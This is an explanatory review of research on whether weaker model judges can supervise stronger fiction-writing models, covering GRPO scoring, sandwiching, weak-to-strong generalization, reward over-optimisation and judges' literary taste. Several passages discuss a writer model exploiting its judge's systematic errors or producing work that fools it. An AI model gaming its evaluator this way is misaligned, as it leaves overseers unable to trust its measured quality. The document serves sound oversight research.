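# Whether weaker model judges can supervise stronger creative writers

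## What it means for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger writer

Developers need feedback on the fiction their language models write, but human readers are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often have a second language model, the judge, evaluate the stories, and use its judgments to train or rank the first model, the writer. (Technical papers call the writer the policy.) There is reason to doubt those judgments when the judge writes no better than the writer.

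Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran a simple version of it. Their writer was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, which wrote 1,000-word short stories. Each of 500 training prompts suggested a topic of one to five words, and the writer produced eight stories per prompt. The judge read each story, wrote a critique and gave a score from 0 to 100. In the simplest condition, the judge was also Qwen3-8B, with different instructions. The training algorithm then adjusted the writer's parameters to make stories like the high scorers more likely and stories like the low scorers less likely. Each step covered eight prompts, or 64 stories, and the process then repeated with new ones.

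### From verdicts to training signal

The raw score matters less in this loop than one might expect. The usual algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each story only with the other stories for the same prompt. It turns a score into an "advantage":

advantage = (story's score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the eight scores are 75, 71, 67, 67, 63, 63, 59 and 55. The average is 65 and the standard deviation is 6, so the best story gets an advantage of +1.67, the worst gets −1.67, and the two at 67 get +0.33 each. Adding 20 points to every score would not change these advantages, so a generous judge and a harsh one train the writer identically if the gaps between their scores are the same. The judge has to rank eight attempts at one prompt by one author, which requires finer distinctions than telling good fiction from bad.

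If all eight scores are equal, the training signal disappears. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) were concerned that a writer's attempts could receive increasingly similar scores as training went on, causing learning to stall. In *POLARIS*, a second project that trains a story writer on a model's verdicts, they therefore added a human-written story to each group as a high-scoring anchor.

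A score out of 100 is a scalar verdict. A judge can also give a pairwise verdict, reading two stories and picking the better one. *UniCreative* (2026) argues for pairs in creative writing, on the ground that "8 out of 10" means little without a fixed point of comparison. The two forms are closely related. A reward model, which is a judge that developers train on records of people's or models' preferences, often outputs a bare score, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in scores into a probability. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it:

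P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B) / β))

Here β sets how noisy the preferences are. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one β gives about 73%.

Leaderboards also use pairwise verdicts, usually reported as Elo ratings. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this system, borrowed from chess, treats each comparison as a match between two models and updates both ratings after the result. On the conventional scale, a 100-point lead predicts a win in 64% of matches and a 400-point lead in 91%. When a model does the judging, an Elo table summarizes that model's picks, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to the other entrants and that judge.

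### Three senses of "weaker"

A "weaker judge" may be a smaller or generally less capable model, a model that writes worse stories, or a model that is worse at telling which of two stories is better. In practice, a model can be weaker in one of these senses but not another, though people often treat them as the same.

A judge may be more capable than a writer in general but weaker at writing. Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, for just under $500, using Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 45 prompts held back from training, the trained model had an Elo rating of 1419, compared with 1335 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also judged the comparisons behind those ratings, which makes them less reliable. But in blind comparisons, human readers preferred the trained model to the original Qwen3.5-9B and placed it about level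 with a model three times its size.

General capability is also a poor guide to judging ability. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of story pairs from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, tests whether judges can identify the story readers preferred. Small general-purpose models did badly, but small reward models trained on such pairs beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the large models without that training.

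The link between how a model writes and how it judges matters most here, and some evidence suggests it is loose. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measured the same models in both roles. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made their stories more predictable, but barely increased their preference for predictable stories as judges. The result covers only one trait in two families of small models. It also doesn't show that they are good judges, since the same training left them with other habits, such as favouring longer stories.

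If "weaker" means worse at judging, the question nearly answers itself. All that the judge contributes to the loop is its verdicts, so a judge whose verdicts on the writer's stories are worthless cannot supervise the writer, whatever else it can do. Ye and Benton give a rough derivation that makes this exact. Call whatever a study treats as the true verdict its reference standard: ordinary readers, expert writers or a stronger model. For one small training step,

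gain in reference score ≈ step size × average of (reference score × judge's advantage)

The judge's advantages average zero within each prompt, so the average on the right is a covariance. It is positive when the judge tends to give higher scores to the stories that the reference standard also scores higher. If the covariance is zero, the writer doesn't improve, and if it is negative, the writer gets worse. The judge's size and the quality of its own prose aren't in the expression, so they matter only to the extent that they predict the covariance. Whether they do is an open empirical question.

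The approximation tends to overestimate improvement. Ye and Benton found that it kept predicting gains at points in training where the reference score was falling.

### Sandwiching and the performance gap

To study any of this, an experimenter needs better verdicts than the judge's, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the judge has misled the writer. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group trains the model, and the experimenter measures how close they come to what the more capable group could have achieved. Cotra listed story-writing as a suitable task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, spelled out the design's key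 rule, which is that the experts take no part in training and only evaluate the result at the end.

Weak-to-strong supervision is closely related but uses models in place of people. A weak model labels a set of examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. A second copy of the stronger model learns from correct labels, to show how well it could have done. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up and tested it on language benchmarks, chess puzzles and preference data. "Weak" in this literature nearly always means small. For instance, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a supervisor of 1 billion parameters with a student of 8 billion. These experiments also differ from fiction writing in that the student learns the supervisor's own task, whereas a writer and its judge do different tasks. The results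 therefore apply to story-writing only by analogy.

Ye and Benton used models for every role in their sandwiching experiment. Claude Opus 4.1, a far larger model from Anthropic, took the place of the human expert. Qwen3-8B was both the judge and the writer, so their simplest condition tests a judge equal to the writer in general capability rather than a weaker one.

Both lines of work report their results as the performance gap recovered:

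performance gap recovered = (achieved − baseline) / (best − baseline)

In their story experiment, Ye and Benton measure the gap between the untrained writer and the same writer trained directly on Opus's scores. Direct training raised the writer's average score from Opus by 39 points. Training on Qwen3-8B's own scores raised it by 3.1 points, recovering 8% of the gap (3.1 / 39 = 0.08).

Even the 8% figure slightly overstates how well the unaided judge does, because Ye and Benton had Opus check the writer every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before its score began to fall. A developer with no stronger model would not know when to stop training.

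Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's own performance as the ratio's baseline, so zero means "no better than the supervisor", whereas in Ye and Benton's work it means "no better than before training". The ratio also becomes unstable when best and baseline are close together; for example, Le and colleagues report one value of 1,537.5%. "Best" always means best by the reference standard, which for these stories is Opus.

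### Over-optimisation

The judge can also stop being useful partway through training. When this happens, the judge's scores keep rising as the writer moves further from its starting point, but the reference standard's scores rise at first, level off and then fall. Over-optimisation is the stretch after the reference standard's scores peak.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve on answers to general instructions, with a large reward model standing in for human preferences and smaller ones as the judges. The simplest method they studied is best-of-n, which generates n texts and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. There the reference score followed

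R = d(α − βd)

where d is the distance from the starting model (the square root of a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), α is the rate of improvement at the outset, and β, unrelated to the noise term above, governs how fast the judge's errors eat into it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs, the fitted formula differs but the rise and fall are the same.

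Gao and colleagues analyse a judge whose score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimising harder against this judge partly selects for lucky errors, but true quality still rises, though by less than the judge's scores suggest. A worse kind of error is therefore needed to explain why quality would fall rather than level off. One candidate is a systematic error, where the judge overrates a feature that the writer can keep adding. In Ye and Benton's runs with an unaided judge, quality began to fall within a few hundred steps, though the starting point varied considerably between runs.

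### Why fiction is a hard case

Cotra contrasts "fuzzy" tasks with the board game Go. A Go program can train on wins and losses, and that signal is enough for it to surpass every human player, even when no human could recognise its moves as good. Fiction has no equivalent of the final score. *LitBench* notes that two authors can write different but equally valid stories from the same prompt.

The lack of an answer key also removes the easiest check on a judge. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy, but they could test this only because their tasks had right answers. For stories, the best available substitute is people's opinions, which differ, and this limits how well any judge can agree with readers in general. How those readers read also matters. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and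 so has an interest in the point, argues that quick votes on public leaderboards reward a strong first impression, while restraint and depth take longer to judge.

Using a stronger model as the reference standard doesn't solve this problem. When Opus graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Ye and Benton also instructed it to insist on logical coherence and to mark down clichés and explicit philosophical musing. Those preferences are defensible, but plenty of admired fiction violates them. So the 39-point improvement reflects the judgment of one model with one set of instructions.

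Sandwiching works only while some person or model is still better at the task than the model being supervised, a limit Cotra acknowledged from the start. Ye and Benton stayed within that limit by training a small writer, which is not the case that worries people most. For a frontier writer, the stronger evaluators would have to be expert human readers, and the model judge was meant to save their time.

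## The case that a judge can recognise better writing than it can produce

Optimists about model judges argue that a judge doesn't need to write as well as the model it supervises. Many people can tell a good novel from a dull one without being able to write a novel, and the optimists expect something similar of language models. They also argue that a judge's mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, and that a capable model trained on crude verdicts can learn to tell good writing from bad more accurately than the judge that gave them. These three arguments don't depend on one another.

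### Evaluating is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation. He calls this a very general principle and gives examples from many fields. Spectators can see who is winning a football match without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Most computer scientists believe that there is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Leike wanted to show that people could supervise AI systems doing research rather than writing fiction, but the principle as he states it would cover a judge reading stories it could not have written.

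Leike's closest example to fiction is peer review, because there is no objective measure of a good paper. He estimates that a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Much of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because the conference rejects most submissions. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). The actual agreement was higher, so the reviewers were detecting something, with about 1% of the effort of writing.

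Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Where buyers can't easily test a product, as with nutritional supplements, poor products flood the market. He leaves open how much easier evaluation is when the evaluator gets no feedback from the real world, for example when reviewing code without running it. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said the real question was whether the exceptions include the tasks people care about.

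Whether fiction is an exception depends on why evaluation is easier than production in other fields. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives three reasons. The first is computational, since checking a solution can take far fewer steps than finding it, but a story has no definite solution to check. The second concerns facts, since picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. The third is aesthetic, and the evidence is simply that people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but can't reproduce it. For models, the most promising mechanism is statistical, and the paper mentions it in connection with facts. Learning the boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning everything about how to construct their members, so a judge needs only to learn what separates better stories from worse ones, not how to get every sentence right.

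A model judge's task also differs from a human reader's. When readers' enjoyment is the reference standard, a reader only has to report a reaction, and can hardly be wrong about it, whereas a model judge has to predict other people's reactions. An editor is a better comparison, since editors choose manuscripts on behalf of readers, and many good editors have never written a novel. But an editor can start from an ordinary human response to the book, and nobody has established that a model has anything that serves the same purpose.

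#### Measuring the gap in models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found a way to compare producing and evaluating on one scale. They trained OpenAI models on human examples of three tasks. The models summarised one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They also said whether a given summary contained flaws, which the study calls discrimination, and wrote critiques that named a flaw. To compare the three, the researchers had a model write two summaries and keep one:

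- The generation score is the average quality of a summary, with no selection.
- The discrimination score is the quality of the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed.
- The critique score is the quality of the summary that drew the less serious critique, with people rating how serious each critique was.

Selecting by discrimination and selecting by critique both beat no selection, except on tasks the models could not do at all. For summaries, discrimination also beat critique, and the difference did not shrink in larger models, so the models could apparently detect flaws that they didn't put into words. Critique did better on two simpler tasks, addition and reading comprehension. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

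This does support the optimists, but the test is easy to pass. Choosing between two summaries at random would match the average, so a judge only slightly better than chance is enough to produce a gap. The models had also learned to spot flaws from human labels, which gives them an advantage over a judge working from instructions alone. Saunders and colleagues list "Evaluation is not always easier than generation" among their limitations, and they question whether critiques make sense as a training signal on subjective tasks, where readers' preferences differ.

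*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies a similar test to creative writing. A model writes several responses to a prompt and selects the one it rates highest, which is then compared in quality with a single attempt. Qwen3-8B gained more from selection than Qwen3-4B did, whatever the number of responses, and both gained more as the number grew. If a model can pick out its own better work, its verdicts should be usable as a reward. Ye and Benton's experiment suggests that they are barely usable, since rewarding Qwen3-8B with its own scores improved its stories only slightly.

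In both tests, the model chooses among its own drafts. Even the best of a hundred is something the model can write, though it rarely does. So the tests show that models can recognise better writing than they usually produce. But a judge supervising a stronger writer has to rank stories it would almost never have written, and neither test includes such stories.

#### Does the human pattern carry over?

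A more basic objection is that people and models may learn to recognise and produce good work in a different order. People generally have to understand good work before they can produce it, but language models train directly on reproducing expert text, so they could learn to produce it without understanding it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested this by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each task had two versions, one that required writing a response and one that required choosing the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing responses but did worse than them at choosing.

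GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a document when the alternatives were about something else, but it was right only 19% of the time when the alternatives were wrong in subtle ways. People remained consistently accurate. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that the story mentions only one design.

These results compare models with people, so they don't show that models find judging harder than writing in absolute terms. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and current models are far better readers. Still, a judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. A judge could do well at telling a competent story from a broken one, which is like the easy version of the summary task, but be of little use in telling two accomplished stories apart, which is like the hard version.

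*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-4 sometimes answered a question correctly but then evaluated the same answer incorrectly. It also sometimes correctly evaluated answers to questions it had got wrong, which is what a judge of a stronger writer has to do.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and again by the quality of their verdicts, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference standard both times. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on a set of mostly technical instructions and 0.84 on a more open-ended set, where 1 would mean an identical order. These figures exclude every pair on which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the two responses swapped places, which removed 51% of the technical pairs and 58% of the open-ended ones. Without this filter, the correlations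 were considerably lower.

On this evidence, a model that writes worse is usually a worse judge too, at least on clear-cut pairs. This counts against the idea that judging ability is independent of writing ability, but it doesn't refute the optimists' main claim, because a ranking of judges doesn't show how accurate the lower-ranked ones are. The eighth-best judge of 15 may still be right often enough to be useful. The order in which the abilities develop may also favour the optimists. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a raw model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones to predict how well it will write after further training, on the premise that recognition is a prerequisite for good writing.

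Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a looser connection. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, including a writing task in which human preferences stand in for right answers. Models that answered well tended to judge well, but the correlation was weak once the researchers controlled for whether the answer under review was correct. Most of the judges were much better at approving good answers than at rejecting bad ones, so their accuracy depended heavily on whether the answers they judged were good. The judges were most lenient on writing, where they approved 23 to 36 percentage points more answers than they should have, compared with 1 to 7 points on school mathematics. Those judges were mostly stronger than the models whose work they assessed, and a weaker judge would probably not be stricter. This is a reason to prefer pairwise verdicts, where a judge can't approve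 everything.

In his talk, Leike proposed testing evaluators by inserting known flaws into good work and checking whether the evaluators find them. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested the editor's skill in fiction in much the same way, by asking language models for feedback on 1,300 deliberately damaged stories. The feedback was specific and mostly accurate, but the models often missed a story's biggest problem and were poor at deciding whether the story needed criticism or praise. A judge like this would make many accurate observations about two stories and still choose the wrong one, because the choice depends on which flaws matter most.

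In all of these tests, nobody has optimised the texts to please the judge. A commenter on the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that once someone does, evaluating work is no longer easier than producing it, because rewarding work that looks good to a judge also rewards work that fools the judge. Leike concedes part of this, noting that Go programs far stronger than any human still lose to simple exploits. The objection is strongest late in training, since at the start any judge whose scores correlate with quality should still improve the writer.

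### Independent errors average out

A judge doesn't need to be right about every pair of stories to rank two writers correctly. Suppose that a judge picks the better writer's story 60% of the time, and that an error on one pair makes an error on the next no more or less likely. The two writers respond to n prompts, where n is odd, and the one that wins more comparisons ranks higher. The chance that this ranking is right is

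P(correct ranking) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons the better writer wins. One comparison gives the right ranking 60% of the time, 25 comparisons give it about 85% of the time, and 101 comparisons about 98%. Model verdicts are cheap, so a developer can easily afford 101 of them. The same reasoning applies to training. Each update combines verdicts on dozens of stories, and errors in random directions largely cancel.

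The 60% in this calculation is not quite the judge's pairwise accuracy. The two would be equal only if the better writer wrote the better story every time, and writers of similar ability trade wins. Suppose instead that readers prefer writer A's story on 60% of prompts, and that the judge agrees with readers on 60% of pairs, whoever wrote the better story. The judge then picks A's story when both are right about it or when readers prefer B and the judge errs:

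0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

With a 52% win rate, 101 comparisons produce the right ranking only about 66% of the time, and reaching 98% takes roughly 2,600. That many comparisons is still feasible for a leaderboard, but a win rate so close to 50% leaves very little margin for other kinds of error.

Independence is the premise most likely to fail. If a judge overrates ornate prose and the better writer's style is plain, the judge might pick the better writer's stories only 40% of the time, and 101 comparisons would then produce the wrong ranking 98% of the time. Repeating comparisons removes random error but doesn't correct a consistent preference, so it can make a wrong ranking more stable. Adding more judges helps only to the extent that they don't share that preference.

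#### Weak judges on questions with right answers

How real judges' errors behave is therefore an empirical question. The best evidence for the optimists is *Correct Looks Better*, which Remeli and Hardt presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They used five benchmarks with known answers, covering school mathematics, graduate-level science, short factual questions and more general reasoning. Where a benchmark was multiple-choice, they removed the options so that models had to answer in their own words. A judge then compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct answer. Remeli and Hardt used these verdicts to compute Bradley–Terry scores for 10 to 27 models per benchmark, then checked the resulting ranking against the models' true accuracy.

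With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the rankings put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. The fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, is the most relevant to weak judges because gpt-oss-20b scored lowest of all the models on it, with 4.9% of its answers correct. Its pairwise verdicts still put four-fifths of the model pairs in the right order, compared with the half expected from guessing. When the same judge was asked whether each answer was correct, one at a time, 38% of the pairs ended up in the wrong order.

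Other weak judges did worse. On SimpleQA, pairwise verdicts from Microsoft's phi-4 put 42% of model pairs in the wrong order, and verdicts from Google's gemma-3-27b put 38% in the wrong order, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma ranked the models better when it graded answers individually, but little of the improvement came from skill. It accepted 91% of the answers that models attempted, and the few it rejected happened to come mostly from the least accurate models. A judge can evidently rank models well while telling very few answers apart, as long as its rejections fall mostly on the least accurate models.

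In about 58% of the study's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judges could not choose by correctness. A ranking based only on those comparisons still put just 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. One cue behind this result was what the study calls echo, where a model continues after its final answer and repeats itself. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, adding such repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When exactly one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect.

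Echo works as a cue because weaker models echo more often. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 98% for a tiny Qwen model. Fiction has similar signs of incompetence, such as loops and lost plot threads, and a weak judge can probably use them to separate poor writers from good ones. But most of these signs are absent among the strongest writers. Judges of fiction would also lack the safeguard that limited echo's influence in the experiment, because no story is the correct one.

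On their conference slides, Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to "this verifiable setting". They did not test models trained to win the comparisons.

### A strong model may learn more than its labeller knows

Averaging can't remove a judge's consistent mistakes, but a strong model that learns from the judge might not copy them. This possibility motivated the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues. A large language model has already learned a great deal about the task from its training text, so the weak supervisor only has to indicate which task it is. If the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate and the real task is familiar, the strong model may learn to do the real task instead of reproducing the errors.

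In creative writing, this could happen in either the judge or the writer. A developer could train a large judge on a small judge's verdicts and then use the large one. Or the developer could train the writer on the small judge's verdicts and rely on the writer's knowledge of good fiction to fill in what the verdicts leave out. The experiments so far are more directly relevant to the first approach.

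GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 language benchmarks when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The benchmarks covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective to reward the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the supervisor. This raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with their smallest supervisor and largest student. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, as one would expect if they relied on their own knowledge.

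Results were much worse for reward modelling, the task most like judging stories. After learning from a weak model's guesses, the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it began to fit the supervisor's errors.

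Recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first trained on the text of the responses, without being told which ones people preferred. It reached 30% to 40% when training also stopped at the best point, but finding that point requires the true labels.

Burns and colleagues leave open why preferences are so much harder than the language benchmarks. One possibility is that a task like sentiment classification has a single natural answer, so a few noisy labels are enough to identify it. A preference between two responses combines many criteria, and the labels have to convey how much each one counts. If that is the reason, fiction should be at least as hard, since readers weigh plot, style and originality differently and a weak judge's labels would have to convey how to weigh them.

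Burns and colleagues worry that their results are too optimistic because their models had already seen human-level performance in their training text, whereas a superhuman skill would have no examples there. That worry hardly applies to a fiction model that writes less well than the best human authors. Its training text includes many great novels, so it already has some skill for a weak judge to bring out. Burns and colleagues did not test this, however, because they measured only the accuracy of the student reward models and never trained another model against them.

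#### When the preferences change

In practice, a judge seldom works on exactly the kind of text it learned from, so Le and colleagues extended the reward-modelling experiment to cover this case. They used six datasets of preferences between chatbot responses, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small teacher on half of the correct labels and had it label the other half. A larger student then learned from the teacher's labels alone. They used two teacher-student pairs, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the two others in the same category, without further training.

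The Llama models that trained on a helpfulness dataset called HelpSteer3 illustrate the outcome. The figures are pairwise accuracy in per cent, so 50 is chance:

| Model and training labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small teacher, correct labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Large student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Large student, teacher's labels, with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
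| Large model, correct labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The strong student that learned only from the teacher's labels beat its teacher on all three datasets. Across both pairs of models, such students outperformed their teachers in 9 of 12 tests on the original dataset and 22 of 24 on a different one. But the student that was right on 76% of HelpSteer3 pairs was right on only 54% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, which is supposed to measure the same quality.

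The change of dataset hurt the student more than the weak labels did. A large model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 61% on Anthropic Helpful, while one trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scored 73%. Across all the tests on unfamiliar datasets, the ordinary student trailed a large model trained on correct labels from the target dataset by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Le and colleagues attribute 5.2 of those points to the change of dataset and 1.2 to the weak teacher.

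ANCHOR, the method in the third row, is meant to reduce these losses. It penalises the student when its internal representations drift far from those it had before preference training, on the theory that weak labels push out useful general knowledge. With ANCHOR, the average loss from weak labels fell to 0.2 points, though most of the loss from changing datasets remained. It didn't always help. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its own teacher's 59.4%.

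Le and colleagues also tested the reward models on a small selection task, picking the best of four responses from UltraFeedback. Random choice would be right 25% of the time. Llama students with ANCHOR picked the best response 55% of the time when trained on UltraFeedback, and between 45% and 49% of the time when trained on another helpfulness dataset. So a judge trained on weak labels from a different dataset was still useful for filtering responses.

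Weak supervision did little harm in this study, but the teachers were not very weak. On the datasets they were trained on, they scored 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points below the large models trained on correct labels. Small judges can evidently learn preferences almost as well as much larger models when they have correct labels. But the study offers little evidence about judges that are far less accurate than the student could be, which is the case where Burns and colleagues found the most trouble.

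None of the six datasets consists of fiction, so the effects may differ in size for stories. But a story judge would face the same kinds of change. A developer might train it on short stories from a web forum and then apply it to literary fiction, or keep using it after training has made the writer's stories very different from those the judge learned from. If the proportions found by Le and colleagues held for fiction, unfamiliar writing would do more damage than weak labels.

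## The case that a judge's own taste sets a ceiling

Sceptics expect judges to have the most trouble with writing that is unfamiliar because it is better than anything the judge would produce. They argue that better writing is partly better in ways a weaker reader doesn't detect, and a judge can't reward what it doesn't detect. They conclude that a writer that learns from the judge's verdicts will stop improving, or drift away from good writing, once it reaches the judge ceiling, the level of writing beyond which the judge no longer reliably tells better from worse.

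Suppose a story follows a man clearing out his dead father's house. One draft ends when he puts two cups on the table and then puts one back. A second ends the same way but adds the sentence "He understood then that grief was a room he would never finish emptying." Many experienced readers would prefer the first, because the gesture already shows his grief. A weak judge might find the first draft flat because it names no emotion and resolves nothing, and score the second higher for emotional depth.

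### What weaker readers miss

An expert reader may prefer a passage for its restraint. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) includes two passages imitating the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, one by a writer from a Master of Fine Arts programme and one by an AI model. All three expert readers preferred the human passage, and one called it "more restrained" and therefore more precise. The last line of the AI passage explained the paragraph before it and ended with "the lukewarm end credits rolling over silence".

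Untrained readers often have different preferences from experts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to AI writing 83% of the time when the AI had only a prompt to work from. Lay readers chose the human text 44% of the time, which is no clear preference. They tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow.

But lay readers' preferences shifted in the same direction as the experts', though much less, after the researchers fine-tuned the AI on high-quality books. Experts chose the AI's text 62% of the time, up from about 17%, and lay readers chose it 69% of the time, up from about 56%. A judge like the lay readers would still give a writer a weak but usable signal.

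Literary theory gives a reason to expect model judges to have particular trouble with restraint. As *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) explains, theorists see gaps and ambiguity as a source of meaning because readers have to fill them in. Research on language models, however, usually treats ambiguity as a failure to follow instructions.

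It's less obvious that a developer should care about qualities most readers miss. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* describes bad taste as the overuse of easy tricks that impress untrained readers and irritate experienced ones. Good taste means avoiding them, which leaves room for subtler patterns. In the essay's thought experiment, a superintelligence dismisses all human art as easy tricks and offers people a sphere that looks featureless to them but has exquisite variations in texture. Few people would give up their novels for the sphere, and the essay raises the question of why they should defer to a human expert who makes the same argument.

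Whether a judge's taste sets a ceiling depends on the reference standard. If the standard is what ordinary readers enjoy, a judge can miss a quality that only experts perceive and be no less accurate. The ceiling argument holds only if some readers perceive more than the judge does and the developer wants to satisfy those readers.

### What models notice

A judge that reads too literally will miss a story's implied meaning, and recent tests suggest that even strong models often read this way. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) asked models to interpret allegories of historical events. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the intended meaning in 26% of the stories, and in up to 73% when it also had information about the author and the reader. It could evidently follow most of the allegories once it knew what kind of meaning to look for, so the ceiling a judge sets may depend partly on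 its instructions.

In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in newer models. They asked 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. One question quotes Othello's declaration of love for Desdemona and asks how it demonstrates his jealousy, but he has no suspicions at that point in the play. Even the strongest models struggled with ambiguity, literary style and misleading assumptions like this one. Parameter count was not significantly associated with the scores, so a developer can't rely on a larger judge to notice more.

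GPT-5.6 Sol also judged answers in that study, and it ranked the 17 models almost exactly as the human experts did, although it assessed a separate set of answers. Sol was given the experts' ideal answer to each question. Its success suggests that a model can reward qualities it might have missed by itself if somebody describes them first, but nobody has written an ideal answer for a new story.

A judge may also find quality that the writing lacks. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports on an experiment that Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, ran on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then asked the models to rate increasingly absurd variations. They consistently rated near-nonsense higher, including phrases such as "eschaton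 pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Because the three original sentences are hardly a model of good restrained prose, the result shows that ornament attracts these judges, but not that they dislike restraint. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the experiment, doubted that people are very different.

*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) comes closer to testing restraint. Moëll wrote imitations of five well-known authors and had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 score them out of 10. Over repeated runs, the imitation of Toni Morrison's gothic style averaged 9.0. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, whose prose is much plainer, averaged 5.8, and R1 usually classified it as news writing. R1 had given the opening of Ishiguro's own *Never Let Me Go* a 9, but it had also recognised the book. There was only one imitation per author, so the Ishiguro one may just have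 been worse.

However, R1 responded to more than fancy vocabulary. When Moëll degraded five famous passages, simplifying the vocabulary lowered R1's scores by an average of 0.4 points, while simplifying the structure lowered them by 2.8 and making the voice generic by 2.3. A reader with no sense of prose style would probably miss those differences in structure and voice.

#### Writing without understanding

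A model might even write the scene with the two cups and then fail to appreciate it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that some models outperformed people at writing responses but not at choosing between them. The paper suggests that because a model learns from a huge number of authors at once, it may get the style of a document right but lose track of the details. If so, a model could end a story on a small gesture because stories often end that way, without understanding what the gesture means. The paper also found that skill at choosing and skill at writing were less closely linked in GPT-4 than in people.

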